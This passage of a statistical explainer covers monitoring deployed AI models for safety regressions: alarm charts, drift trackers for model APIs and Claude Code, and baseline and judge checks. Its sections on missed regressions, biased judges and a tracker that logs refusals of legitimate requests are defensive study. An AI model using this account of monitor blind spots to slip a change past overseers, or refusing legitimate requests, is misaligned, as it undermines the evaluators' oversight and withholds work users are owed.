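| 0.1% to 0.2% | 11,900 | 25 |

A rise of one percentage point is easier to detect from 1% than from 5% because it doubles the rate. But even a doubling takes a long time to detect when the starting rate is very low, since most nights have no violations.

The same threshold doesn't give the same protection against false alarms in every row. In theory, *h* = ln 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 prompts between false alarms, which is less than a quarter of a night. The true average is much longer because each prompt contributes little evidence. It is roughly 100,000 prompts, or seven months, for the chart that looks for a rise from 5% to 6%, but only two to three months for the 1% to 2% chart. Raising the second chart's threshold to about 5.6 also gives it seven months, but increases its detection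 delay to about 1,400 prompts.

When the baseline violation rate is 5%, scoring each prompt separately detects a small regression no faster than Page's chart on nightly rates with the same average run length. Scoring prompts separately helps when violations are rare, or when a serious regression could trigger an alarm partway through a night.

If a chart is designed to detect a doubling from 5% to $p_1 = 10\%$, its score tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 7.2%, so it can detect a rise to 6% only by chance. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that store answers and reuse them until they go stale. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length if the score rises on average after a change, but as a power of the average run length if the score falls on average, so detection then takes far longer.

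Many such agents count successes and failures equally. For a stored answer whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, Zhou and colleagues calculate that one failure should count as much as about seven successes. With these weights, an agent detects the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than with equal weights and the same protection against false alarms.

The chart also assumes that violations fall at random within a night, so the order of the prompts matters. If a fixed suite puts its hardest prompts together, an ordinary night's 24 violations could come almost in a row and raise the score to nearly 4.4, just below the threshold. Shuffling the prompts every night prevents this.

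### The same chart in a system that chooses providers

In FACET, a system that sends each query to the cheapest provider whose answers are good enough, He and colleagues use the yes-or-no chart. FACET first certifies a provider for a type of task and then monitors its answers with *h* = ln 100. The baseline is the provider's accuracy at certification. The level to detect is ten points below that accuracy or two points below the task's minimum, whichever is lower. By the formula above, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% would take about 136 queries to detect.

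When the researchers replayed recorded answers with artificial drops in quality, the delay in detecting them closely followed 1/KL. A 36-hour live trial with 12 providers and 538 queries provides little evidence about detection, because no provider's quality collapsed during it.

In the live trial, small samples led FACET to wrongly suspend providers on a coding test. He and colleagues responded by using confidence intervals and raising the minimum sample from 12 answers to 20. The monitoring baseline has the same weakness. At a true accuracy of 85%, an estimate from 12 answers has a standard error of about ten points, as large as the drop the chart is meant to find.

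The FACET simulations also included faulty judges. When the judge made random errors on 20% of answers, FACET routed queries very cautiously, sending 95% to 97% of them to its expensive fallback provider. A judge that favoured a deteriorating provider did more damage. When it marked 90% of that provider's wrong answers as correct, 37% of all queries went to a provider below the required quality. Checking the provider against known correct answers before certifying it, and checking 5% of its answers afterwards, reduced that share to 7%. For a safety suite, the corresponding danger is a judge that misses the particular kind of unsafe response the new version produces.

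### Many suites at once

Most developers run more than one suite. If 20 independent suites each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Twenty Page's charts, each with an average run length of 338 nights, together produce a false alarm about every 17 nights.

The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for several update dates, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of suites. With 20 suites, Page's chart needs an average run length of 20 × 338 nights between false alarms for each suite. This raises the threshold from 4 to about 7, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 8.3 nights to about 14. The correction works even if the suites are correlated, but it is then stricter than necessary.

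Benjamini and Hochberg's method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, provided the suites are independent or positively correlated. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *i*th with 0.05 × *i*/20, and flags every suite up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the rest exceed 0.05, the evaluator flags three suites, but would flag only one with Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0025. Benjamini and Hochberg's method suits cases where people will investigate the flagged suites, while Bonferroni's is better if any alarm automatically blocks a release.

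Pooling everything into one rate avoids the correction but, as mentioned earlier, can hide a concentrated regression. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven dimensions of behavior fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. Suppose the 475 prompts in the running example cover 19 topics with 25 prompts each, and the whole one-point regression falls on one topic. That topic's rate rises from 5% to 24%. Even with *h* raised to ln 2,000 to allow for 19 topic charts and one pooled chart, a yes-or-no chart designed for such a rise would need about 37 of the topic's prompts, or a night and a half, to detect it. The pooled chart would need 16 nights at that threshold. If the regression were spread evenly, the pooled chart would be better, so there is a good case for running both.

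An evaluator who picks the worst of many results will usually overestimate the regression. Kaplan wrote new questions for the dimensions that had moved most, and the measured drop in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12. Retesting a flagged topic with fresh prompts gives a fairer estimate and removes many false alarms. If unrelated suites all raise alarms on the same night, the evaluator should check the server and the judge before concluding that the model has regressed.

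## What running monitors have caught and missed

Several projects test deployed models every day or every hour and publish what they find. Each had to choose a window, a baseline and an alarm rule, so their records show how such choices work outside a simulation. Nearly all of them measure whether a model has changed or how capable it is, not how safely it behaves. (The smallest detectable drops, the chances that a history contains no change, and the figures for the running example are worked arithmetic.)

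### Monitors that detect any change

The largest record comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model) run by ten companies. They ignored the answer and recorded log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its most likely first tokens (words or parts of words). These numbers vary a little between identical requests, partly because of server load, but their averages stay steady if nothing changes.

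Every hour, the monitor averages the newest 24 readings for each token, does the same for the 24 readings before them, and takes the average absolute difference between the two sets. It raises an alarm if this difference is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values. A threshold that high makes sense because the monitor made about 375,000 comparisons, and a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate would have raised about 19,000 alarms even if no model had ever changed. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper, warns that small false-alarm rates add up until people ignore the alarms.

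Two days of readings is a very short window. After a sudden change, the difference between the window's two halves grows for 24 hours as new readings fill the newer half, then shrinks back to normal over the next 24. The monitor can therefore detect the change only within those two days, before the changed model becomes its baseline. It can barely detect a gradual change. If the averages move by 3.0 over 30 days, the two halves differ by only about 0.1 at any time, a tenth of the minimum for an alarm.

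Another problem can arise if the running mean and standard deviation include every value up to the previous hour, because a sudden change then inflates the standard deviation as it comes in. The difference can exceed 12 standard deviations only in the first three hours, when it has reached at most an eighth of its full size. For the difference to be above 1.0 by then, the full change would have to be at least 8. An evaluator who copies the rule should calculate the standard deviation from older values only.

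In just over four months, the monitor flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Thirty-four were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. In one case the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record of which alarms were right. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

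The 37 alarms work out at 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, a history of 100 nights has a 79% chance of containing none, a history of 300 nights 49%, and a history of 1,000 nights 9%. So an evaluator who collects the 300 observations that Quesenberry recommended for a control chart would have about an even chance of mixing two versions, even if the model's name never changed. Many of these changes may not affect safety, and the rate differs between companies. Endpoints at Fireworks changed 2.2 times a year on average, while the monitor found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. (Zero alarms in 6.9 years is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year.)

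Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 23% of the reachable ones did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the first token of each answer. The evaluator sets the temperature to zero and sends many very short prompts, three times each, to find "border inputs". For these prompts, the two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability, so the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can widen the gap, after which the model always gives the same token.

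For each endpoint in the live trial, the researchers sampled up to five border inputs 50 times each to create a fixed reference. They then took three new samples per input every day and measured how far the mix of tokens had moved from that reference, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no tokens in common). They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least as long.

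After 23 days, 8 of the 53 endpoints met that rule. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Two of the other alarms, for a DeepSeek model at two other companies, may have a similar cause. Eight changes in 23 days works out to 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log probabilities. At that rate, a history of 100 nights has a 52% chance of containing no change. But with so few alarms and a different set of endpoints, the higher rate could easily be due to chance.

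B3IT compares the model with a fixed reference, so a gradual change accumulates until it crosses the threshold. But its four-day requirement means that it misses short faults, and its threshold of 0.5 means that it can miss smaller changes. If a border input was evenly split between two tokens and the model now always gives one of them, the distance is exactly 0.5, so the average usually passes the threshold only if the model also starts to give new tokens.

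The underlying methods are much more sensitive than the live alarm rules. In laboratory tests on altered open-weight models, B3IT gave a model with a single step of extra training a higher change score than an unaltered one 87% of the time. Log-probability tracking averaged 91.5% over a range of alterations, while a test of 100 algebra questions averaged 87.8%. The uncertainty ranges of those two results overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking is its cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

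### What a detected change means for safety

Neither monitor shows whether a changed model is less safe. The first token after "x" is unrelated to whether the model refuses harmful requests, and moving the model to different chips can set off the same alarm as new weights. The monitors can also miss changes that matter for safety. If a company removed a filter that acts only on biology questions, the model would respond to "x" exactly as before.

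An outside evaluator can still use the alarms in place of the update log. Once a monitor has dated a change, the evaluator can compare safety results from before and after that date. Because the date doesn't come from the safety results, the lower threshold for a known date still applies. Chauvin and colleagues suggest a similar approach, running a cheap monitor all the time and investigating more fully after each alarm. In a later summary, *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin writes that the monitoring continues and that a website with live results is in progress.

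### The Claude Code tracker and the January 2026 fault

Marginlab, an independent group, tracks the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Every day it runs 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark and compares the pass rates for the last day, week and month with a baseline. Because it judges the same results over three windows, it comes closer than the other monitors to a live test of window length. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change must reach 13.8 percentage points to be significant with 50 results, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400.

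In late January 2026, the 30-day comparison showed a significant drop of about four points, while the one-day and seven-day comparisons showed no significant drop. A Claude Code team member then confirmed that a fault had entered the harness, the software around the model, on 26 January and that the company had rolled it back on 28 January.

The fault can't explain most of the four-point drop in the 30-day average, even though the long window appears to have caught it. The fault was present on at most three days, so it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 40 points, or by 29 points if the average covered only the 22 days since the chart began on 8 January. Even a 29-point fall would have lowered the seven-day average by at least 12 points, far beyond its threshold. Most of the drop must therefore have come from something else, such as an earlier decline or chance.

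Chance is a realistic explanation because the thresholds appear to allow for noise in the recent results but not in the baseline, which is also an average. If the baseline also rested on 1,400 results and the pass rate was about 58%, a difference would need to be about 3.7 points to be significant, not 2.3, and a four-point drop would barely qualify. Checking three windows every day makes a false alarm more likely still.

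A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would give 1,500 results a day, enough for even the one-day comparison to detect a change of about 2.5 points, so the evaluator wouldn't need a month-long window to find a four-point drop. The obstacle is money. Marginlab's developer put the cost of running 50 tasks a day at $100 to $150 at ordinary prices.

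Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying it always uses the latest release of Claude Code. That is the right choice for a tracker meant to show what customers get, but a month of results can then cover several versions of Claude Code, so a drop could come from either the model or Claude Code itself.

### LiveNerf and the limits of a ten-day window

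LiveNerf is an open-source project that checks whether Claude Opus 5.5 has become worse since its launch in September 2026. Its developer, NinjaHawk, first asked the model 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects, four times each (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026). For about 97% of the questions, the model was either right all four times or wrong all four times. LiveNerf keeps 78 questions that the model got right only some of the time, and asks them every day with the same version of Claude Code and the same grading.

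| Days | Accuracy | Change from baseline | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 58.4% | baseline | – |
| 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 points | 1.8 |
| 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 points | 1.8 |

The reported changes differ slightly from the gaps between the averages. The 1.8 is a standard error, so the 95% interval for the last window runs from about −5 to +2 points. NinjaHawk estimates that a ten-day window can reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more, and concludes only that LiveNerf has found no lasting change on these questions.

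The choice of questions makes this figure better than it looks. If an update affected only the 78 uncertain questions, a 6.6-point drop on them would lower accuracy on all 2,336 by just 0.2 points. In a safety suite, such a panel would miss new failures on questions that the model used to get right every time, as would the filter that Kübler and colleagues recommend.

A longer baseline would help only up to a point, as in the fixed comparison at an update date. Even with a perfectly known baseline, the standard error would fall only from 1.8 to about 1.3 points, and the smallest detectable change would fall only from 6.6 to 4.7 points.

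NinjaHawk also tested LiveNerf on deliberate changes, which few monitoring projects do. Switching the model's reasoning effort from high to low lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, which wasn't significant at the 5% level. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3. Those checks used fewer answers than a ten-day window, but they still show that finding no significant drop in accuracy is only weak evidence that a model hasn't changed.

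Answer length was a better signal. Low effort cut output tokens by 62%, and the older model used about 23% fewer tokens. In the daily series, the median stayed between 588 and 606 tokens, which is some evidence against a large cut in effort. A safety pipeline could record answer length with almost no extra work, but a change in length would be a reason to investigate rather than evidence of a regression.

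The project also found eight apparently wrong answer keys and about 30 ambiguous questions among the 80 it reviewed. It kept the panel unchanged because correcting it midway would have changed the measurement. The error from a wrong answer key, like a judge's constant bias, largely cancels out when results are compared over time.

### A running score on live models

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes the only one of these trackers that uses a test from the CUSUM family. The site covers 25 models and runs separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use. Each detector applies the Page–Hinkley test to the median score for each day. It measures how far the median falls below the average of all results so far, subtracts a tolerance of 0.01, and adds the result to a running total. For coding and reasoning, it raises an alarm when the gap between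 the total and its lowest value to date reaches 0.30. For tool use, the gap has to stay above 0.50 for three days in a row. Detectors become active after ten days of results and restart whenever the test's configuration changes.

A longer history helps this method, as it helps a self-starting chart, because the baseline includes results from after a change. The constants only make sense for scores between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.30 means 30 percentage points added up over several days. Suppose every median equals its true level and a model then gets permanently worse by five points. The coding detector raises an alarm after eight days if it has 100 days of history, and after 16 days if it has ten. If the drop is four points, it raises an alarm after 11 days with 100 days of history and never does with ten.

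The site also has a faster monitor for sudden collapses. Every hour it runs two fixed tasks and compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous seven days. It raises an alarm only if scores fall by at least 12 points with a p-value below 0.01. When the site replayed its records with 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 added, the monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of four hours. But if the seven-day baseline keeps moving during an incident, a lasting drop of 20 points would look smaller than 12 points within about four days, and the alarm could close even though the model hadn't recovered.

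On 8 November 2026, all 75 main detectors were active and none had raised an alarm. One day without alarms could mean either that the models were stable or that the detectors were too insensitive. The site sells a service that steers requests away from models with open alarms, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting its alarms.

AI Stupid Level comes closer than the other trackers to measuring safety. It scores safety compliance in its tool-use tasks and records refusals separately from wrong answers. But its refusal records are meant to show when a model starts refusing legitimate requests, while safety evaluators mostly worry about a model starting to answer harmful requests.

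The next table gives the smallest drop that would reach each tracker's alarm threshold if there were no noise. It uses the published thresholds for Marginlab, a 99% threshold for LiveNerf and the coding detector for AI Stupid Level. The scores come from different tasks, so points are not comparable across trackers.

| Tracker | Lasting drop | Drop that lasts three days |
|---|---|---|
| Marginlab | 2.3 points (30-day window) | 11 points (seven-day window) |
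| LiveNerf | 4.6 points | 15 points |
| AI Stupid Level, 10 days of history | 4.5 points | 13 points |
| AI Stupid Level, 100 days of history | 1.9 points | 11 points |

All three monitors can detect a small decline only if it lasts for weeks. AI Stupid Level's detector would need a little over two months to detect a drop of 1.9 points. A fault as brief as the one in January, which Anthropic fixed within about two days, would have to be severe to set off any of them.

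### Faults that the tests didn't cover

Changing the window wouldn't have solved the main problem behind the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic traced them to three separate changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium reasoning effort by default instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
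- From 16 to 20 April, the instruction to keep answers short, mentioned earlier, made the model's coding worse.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

Monitors that send prompts directly to the model through Anthropic's API could not detect any of the three faults, because all three were in the products built on top of the model. A test of Claude Code itself could also miss the second fault, which was triggered when a session sat idle for an hour. A benchmark that starts a new session for each task and works without a break never creates that condition, so collecting a longer history of its results would not reveal the fault.

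The choice of baseline would have mattered for the other two faults. The first lasted 34 days, so from early April a 30-day moving baseline would have contained only medium-effort results, and the return to high effort would have looked like an improvement. A baseline fixed in February would have avoided this.

The third fault, an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt, was introduced on 16 April, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. For anyone who switched to the new model that day, comparing results from before and after would have mixed the effects of the two changes. Anthropic separated them by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and rerunning a broader set of evaluations. It had tested the instruction for several weeks before release without finding a regression, so the broader tests were what revealed it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for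 each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

Something similar had happened in August 2025, when three infrastructure bugs overlapped. One was the routing error mentioned earlier, which at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to traffic distribution made it much more common. Anthropic admitted afterwards that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and that its evaluations hadn't captured the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

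A fault that affects so few requests is almost impossible to detect in an overall rate. Suppose a similar fault doubled the violation rate from 5% to 10% on the requests it affected. If those requests were 0.8% of traffic, the overall rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points, and the running example's suite would need about 4,900 nights to detect the rise with 80% power, even with a perfect baseline. If they were 16% of traffic, as in the worst hour, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 points, and 13 nights would be enough.

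The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. An evaluator who runs the whole suite over one connection could therefore miss such a fault, or encounter it so often that they mistake it for a change in the model. Spreading the prompts over several accounts and connections would give a more typical result. Anthropic's remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

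## Setting the window, the baseline and the alarm rule

A pipeline doesn't have to pick one of the four positions. It can test at the date of every known update and run a chart in between, with a window as long as the comparable history allows. In the running example, 40 runs of the current version exist when the developer ships an update. (All figures for the example are worked arithmetic, and those for Page's chart use Siegmund's approximation.)

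### Logging every change

Testing for a change at an update requires knowing when the update happened, so the procedure starts with a log. For each run, the log should record the model identifier, the system prompt, the safeguards, the reasoning setting and the server or provider. It should also record the judge and its instructions, the prompt set and the harness version. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) adds the retrieval system and the document collection for products that look up documents before answering, because a change to either can alter behavior without any visible change to the product's code. The pipeline should store full responses as well as verdicts, since someone may need to score the responses again.

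A company that builds on another firm's model can log less. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a routine for such companies. The company writes a "production contract" stating the behavior it requires, and groups its test prompts by risk. A "compatibility gate" then holds back any update that misses the threshold in any group until someone has reviewed it.

They tried this by hand on seven Claude models through the web interface, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. The interface shows no fixed version number, so they could log only the model's name and the time. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they think may hint at an unannounced change to the model. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

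### From the smallest regression that matters to the number of runs

Next, the evaluator decides how large a regression has to be before it matters. Converting percentages into cases helps. If a product receives 200,000 requests a month like those in the suite, a one-point rise in the unsafe response rate means 2,000 more unsafe responses a month. A developer might tolerate that for mild insults but not for help with weapons, so the limit can differ by category.

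The limit then determines the number of post-update runs. A two-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To do so 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. With *m* old runs, *r* new ones and a shift of δ, this gives

$$r = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1 + r/m)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a one-point regression takes about eight new runs with a very long history, and about ten if there are four times as many old runs as new ones. If the number of old runs, *m*, is fixed, the number of new runs needed is *r* = 7.84/(δ² − 7.84/*m*), rounded up in the next table.

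| Smallest regression that matters | 40 old runs | 100 old runs | Very long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 146 | 46 | 32 |
| 1 point | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 points | 3 | 2 | 2 |

An evaluator with only 40 old runs would need almost five months to detect a half-point rise. Using 1,900 prompts a night instead of 475 halves σ and shortens the wait to ten nights, but only if the old runs were also that large. If the evaluator enlarges the suite after the update, the error in the old baseline remains and the test takes 37 nights. It is therefore better to choose the limit and the matching suite size well before the next update.

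Instead of testing nightly, a developer can run all 4,750 prompts on a release candidate in one day, before any customer uses it. Those runs should cover several servers.

Without such a calculation, a threshold can be far too strict or too lenient. Chishti and colleagues illustrate their gate with a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of one group of tests and have no security violations in another. They used intuitive thresholds in their own trial and list statistical calibration as an open problem. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a suite of 475 prompts will produce at least one violation 38% of the time, so the "no violations" rule would often block an unchanged model. With 25 prompts, the rule can be too lenient, because a clean result is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 11%.

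### The update test and the chart

On the tenth night after the update, the evaluator makes one comparison. Suppose the 40 old runs average 5.0% and the ten new ones 5.9%. The standard error is √(1/40 + 1/10), or 0.35 points, so the difference is 2.5 standard errors and the test raises an alarm. If the same prompts are available for both versions, a paired test can detect the difference with less data.

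The evaluator has to fix the number of nights in advance. Testing every night for ten nights and stopping at the first result above 1.96 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%. An evaluator who wants to test on all ten nights can use a threshold of about 2.56 instead, which keeps the overall rate near 5% but makes each test less sensitive.

If the update passes, the evaluator uses Page's chart to detect changes that nobody logged. The new version has only ten runs of its own at first, so the chart needs the threshold of 10.6 calculated earlier to have a 90% chance of an average run length of at least 338 nights. At that threshold, a one-point regression takes about three weeks to detect. Once the version has 40 runs, the evaluator can recalculate the baseline, lower the threshold to 5.9 and expect to detect the same regression in 12 nights. If the developer replaces the model every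 month, no version reaches 40 nightly runs, so the evaluator has to rely mostly on the update test.

After that, the baseline should stay frozen. Suppose the violation rate rises by 0.02 points a night. If the baseline were the average of the previous 30 nights, it would rise too, and the newest result would be only 0.31 points above it on average, however long the rise continued. That is below the chart's allowance of 0.5, so the chart would not tend to move towards an alarm. With a frozen baseline and no noise, the chart would raise an alarm on night 49, when the rate reached 5.98%.

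### Previous version, fixed anchor or pooled history

The update test above compares the new version with the one before it, which is the right comparison for judging a single update but unsafe as the only one. Suppose five successive updates each raise the violation rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 5% to 7.5%. Each version has 40 runs by the time the next one ships, and each test uses the first ten runs of the new version. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the new version and each of three possible baselines, with the chance of detecting a rise in brackets.

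| Update | New rate | Previous version | Fixed anchor (the original version) | All earlier runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.5 (29%) | 0.5 (29%) | 0.5 (29%) |
| 2 | 6.0% | 0.5 (29%) | 1.0 (81%) | 0.75 (61%) |
| 3 | 6.5% | 0.5 (29%) | 1.5 (99%) | 1.0 (86%) |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.5 (29%) | 2.0 (almost 100%) | 1.25 (97%) |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.5 (29%) | 2.5 (almost 100%) | 1.5 (almost 100%) |

Each update has a 71% chance of passing when compared with the previous version. If the tests are roughly independent, all five updates pass about 18% of the time, and at most one raises an alarm more than half the time. A busy team could easily put a single alarm down to chance. When updates are compared with the anchor instead, the erosion is hard to miss by the third update.

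Pooled history does fairly well here only because the older versions were safer. If they had been less safe, pooling would have hidden the rise, so runs from another version belong in a baseline only when that version's rate is almost identical. A pooled baseline also has no clear meaning. The average before the fifth update is 6%, a rate most of the pooled versions never had.

Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, reach the same conclusion about anchors from a different problem. They maintain an AI agent that audits mortgage application documents at the Canadian bank BMO. Their system repeatedly rewrites the agent's written procedures and accepts a new version only if its pass rate in every category of case is at least (1 − ε) times the pass rate at the start of the maintenance run, where ε is a small tolerance. They point out that if each version were compared only with the version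 before it, the minimum pass rate could fall to (1 − ε)^*t* of the original after *t* rewrites. With a tolerance of 5%, ten rewrites could cut a pass rate by about 40%.

Their anchor lasts for only one maintenance run, though. The next run starts from the last one's output, so losses could still build up across runs. To counter this, they keep a growing pool of cases that earlier versions solved and include a sample of them in every later evaluation. A safety team could do the same with prompts that once drew an unsafe response and no longer do. The team should report those results separately, because a collection of past failures can't give an unbiased estimate of the overall violation rate.

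A safety pipeline needs to compare each new version with both the previous version and an anchor. The natural choice of anchor is the version that evaluators originally approved. If a new version fails only the comparison with the anchor, the damage probably came from several updates, and rolling back the latest one won't undo most of it. An error in the anchor's measured rate affects every later comparison with it, so evaluators should run the anchor more times than an ordinary version. Developers should also keep the anchor model runnable so they can test it with new prompts and a new judge. Once a provider retires the model, an outside evaluator has only its stored responses.

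### When to reset the baseline

A frozen baseline still has to change sometimes. These rules cover the usual cases:

- After an update that has passed against both the previous version and the anchor, start a new chart baseline from the new version's own runs. Before lowering the threshold at 40 runs, compare those runs with the anchor again, in case the model got worse while the baseline was being built.
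- After a change of judge, prompt set or harness, start a new baseline even if the model is the same, and measure the size of the jump by using the old and new equipment side by side.
- After a lasting improvement, lower the baseline. If the rate falls to 4% and the baseline stays at 5%, a later return to 5% will never look like a regression.
- After an alarm, set the chart's score back to zero but keep the baseline until a person has recorded the cause.

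If software resets the baseline after every alarm, it compares later results with the already worsened rate. The failure rate could rise from 5% to 6% to 7% with one alarm at each step, and between alarms the dashboard would look as healthy as it did at the start.

Resetting the baseline automatically after an alarm does harm even when the alarm is false. With a threshold of 5.9 and an allowance of 0.5, the score can climb from zero to the alarm in 12 nights only if the results average at least 0.5 + 5.9/12, or 0.99, standard deviations above the baseline. Those results will therefore average about 6%, even though the model's true rate is still 5%. A new baseline set from them would be about one point too high, and the next real one-point regression would match it.

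The team can reset the chart if it investigates and decides to accept a higher rate, perhaps because the update fixes something more serious. The anchor should stay where it is, so that the accepted rise still counts towards the total.

### Telling a changed model from a changed measurement

In the running example, the rise from 5.0% to 5.9% that set off the alarm could come from the model or from the way the pipeline measures it. Two checks help separate these causes.

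A control arm is an unchanged model run through the same pipeline every night, with the same prompts, harness and judge. Unlike a null test, which estimates noise, it runs permanently and shows whether something has shifted results across the whole pipeline. Suppose the control averages 5.0% over the 40 nights before the update and 5.1% over the ten nights after it. The 95% interval for its change is −0.6 to 0.8 points, which excludes a pipeline-wide shift of 0.9 points.

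Subtracting the control's result from the main model's every night reduces the noise only if the correlation between the two models' nightly results is above one half. If the results are independent, subtraction doubles the variance, and the power of the ten-night test falls from 81% to 52%. Unless the correlation is above one half, the control works better as a separate check.

The control should also have a violation rate similar to the main model's. If it refuses every harmful request, its score won't change when the judge starts to miss unsafe responses. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own hardware is the least likely to change, but it can't reveal a fault on the provider's servers. An older version from the same provider can, as long as the provider doesn't change it.

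The other check isolates the judge by having it rescore stored responses from the baseline period. The responses are the same, so a systematic difference has to come from the scoring. Suppose the judge originally found 238 violations in 4,750 stored responses and now finds 285, a rise from 5% to 6%. It changed 71 labels, or 1.5%, about the same share that Kaplan's unchanged classifier changed on a second pass. But 59 of the changes went from safe to unsafe and only 12 went the other way, which is far too uneven for chance. If the judge has changed, the evaluator can rescore the whole stored history with the new one and continue the series on the new scale, without querying the model again.

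| Stored responses, scored again | Control arm | Updated model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Changed | Judge |
| Same | Changed | Changed | Prompts, harness or shared servers |
| Same | Same | Changed | The model or the product around it |

Neither check can reveal a judge whose bias changes with the new version's style. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example of a judge that correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If the 90% falls to 87% for the updated system, a true improvement of 2 percentage points appears as a decline of 0.25 points. In a safety suite, a judge might catch 90% of the old version's unsafe responses but only 75% of the new version's. The true unsafe rate could then rise from 5.6% to 6.7% while the measured rate stayed at 5%.

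Human labels on responses from both versions can be used to estimate the judge's error rates on each version and correct for them. A sample too small for that can still put a bound on the error. If the labels in Schultzberg's example show only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, the true change is between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

### Why silence is not proof of safety

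If the ten new runs had averaged 5.5% instead of 5.9%, the difference would be 1.4 standard errors and the test would raise no alarm. But the 95% interval for the change would run from −0.2 to 1.2 points, which includes the one-point regression.

Ordinary tests also favor a developer who tests too little. With only three post-update runs, a one-point regression goes undetected 61% of the time. If the developer sets a margin, testing too little makes the update harder to pass. The margin, like DISCERN's tolerance, is the largest rise the developer will accept, and the update passes only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise is below the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, the one-sided form of an equivalence test.

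With a margin of one point, 40 old runs and ten new ones, an update passes if the measured rise is below 0.42 points. An unchanged model passes 88% of the time, and a model with a one-point regression passes 5% of the time. With only three new runs, the model with the regression still passes 5% of the time, but the unchanged model passes only 51% of the time.

The developer has to log the margin beforehand, or they could choose one that fits the result. The margin should also apply to the comparison with the anchor, since a half-point rise passes a one-point margin 41% of the time.

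Some results will be inconclusive. At 5.5%, the upper bound is 1.08 points, just above the margin, but there is no clear sign of a regression. More runs can resolve such a result if the team planned for a second look. With two planned looks, using 1.88 standard errors for the bound instead of 1.64 keeps the chance of wrongly passing a one-point regression at about 5%.

A two-sided equivalence test is useful for deciding whether to keep an old baseline after a supposedly harmless change, because a fall would make the baseline wrong just as a rise would. With the same runs and margin, an unchanged model passes this test 76% of the time.

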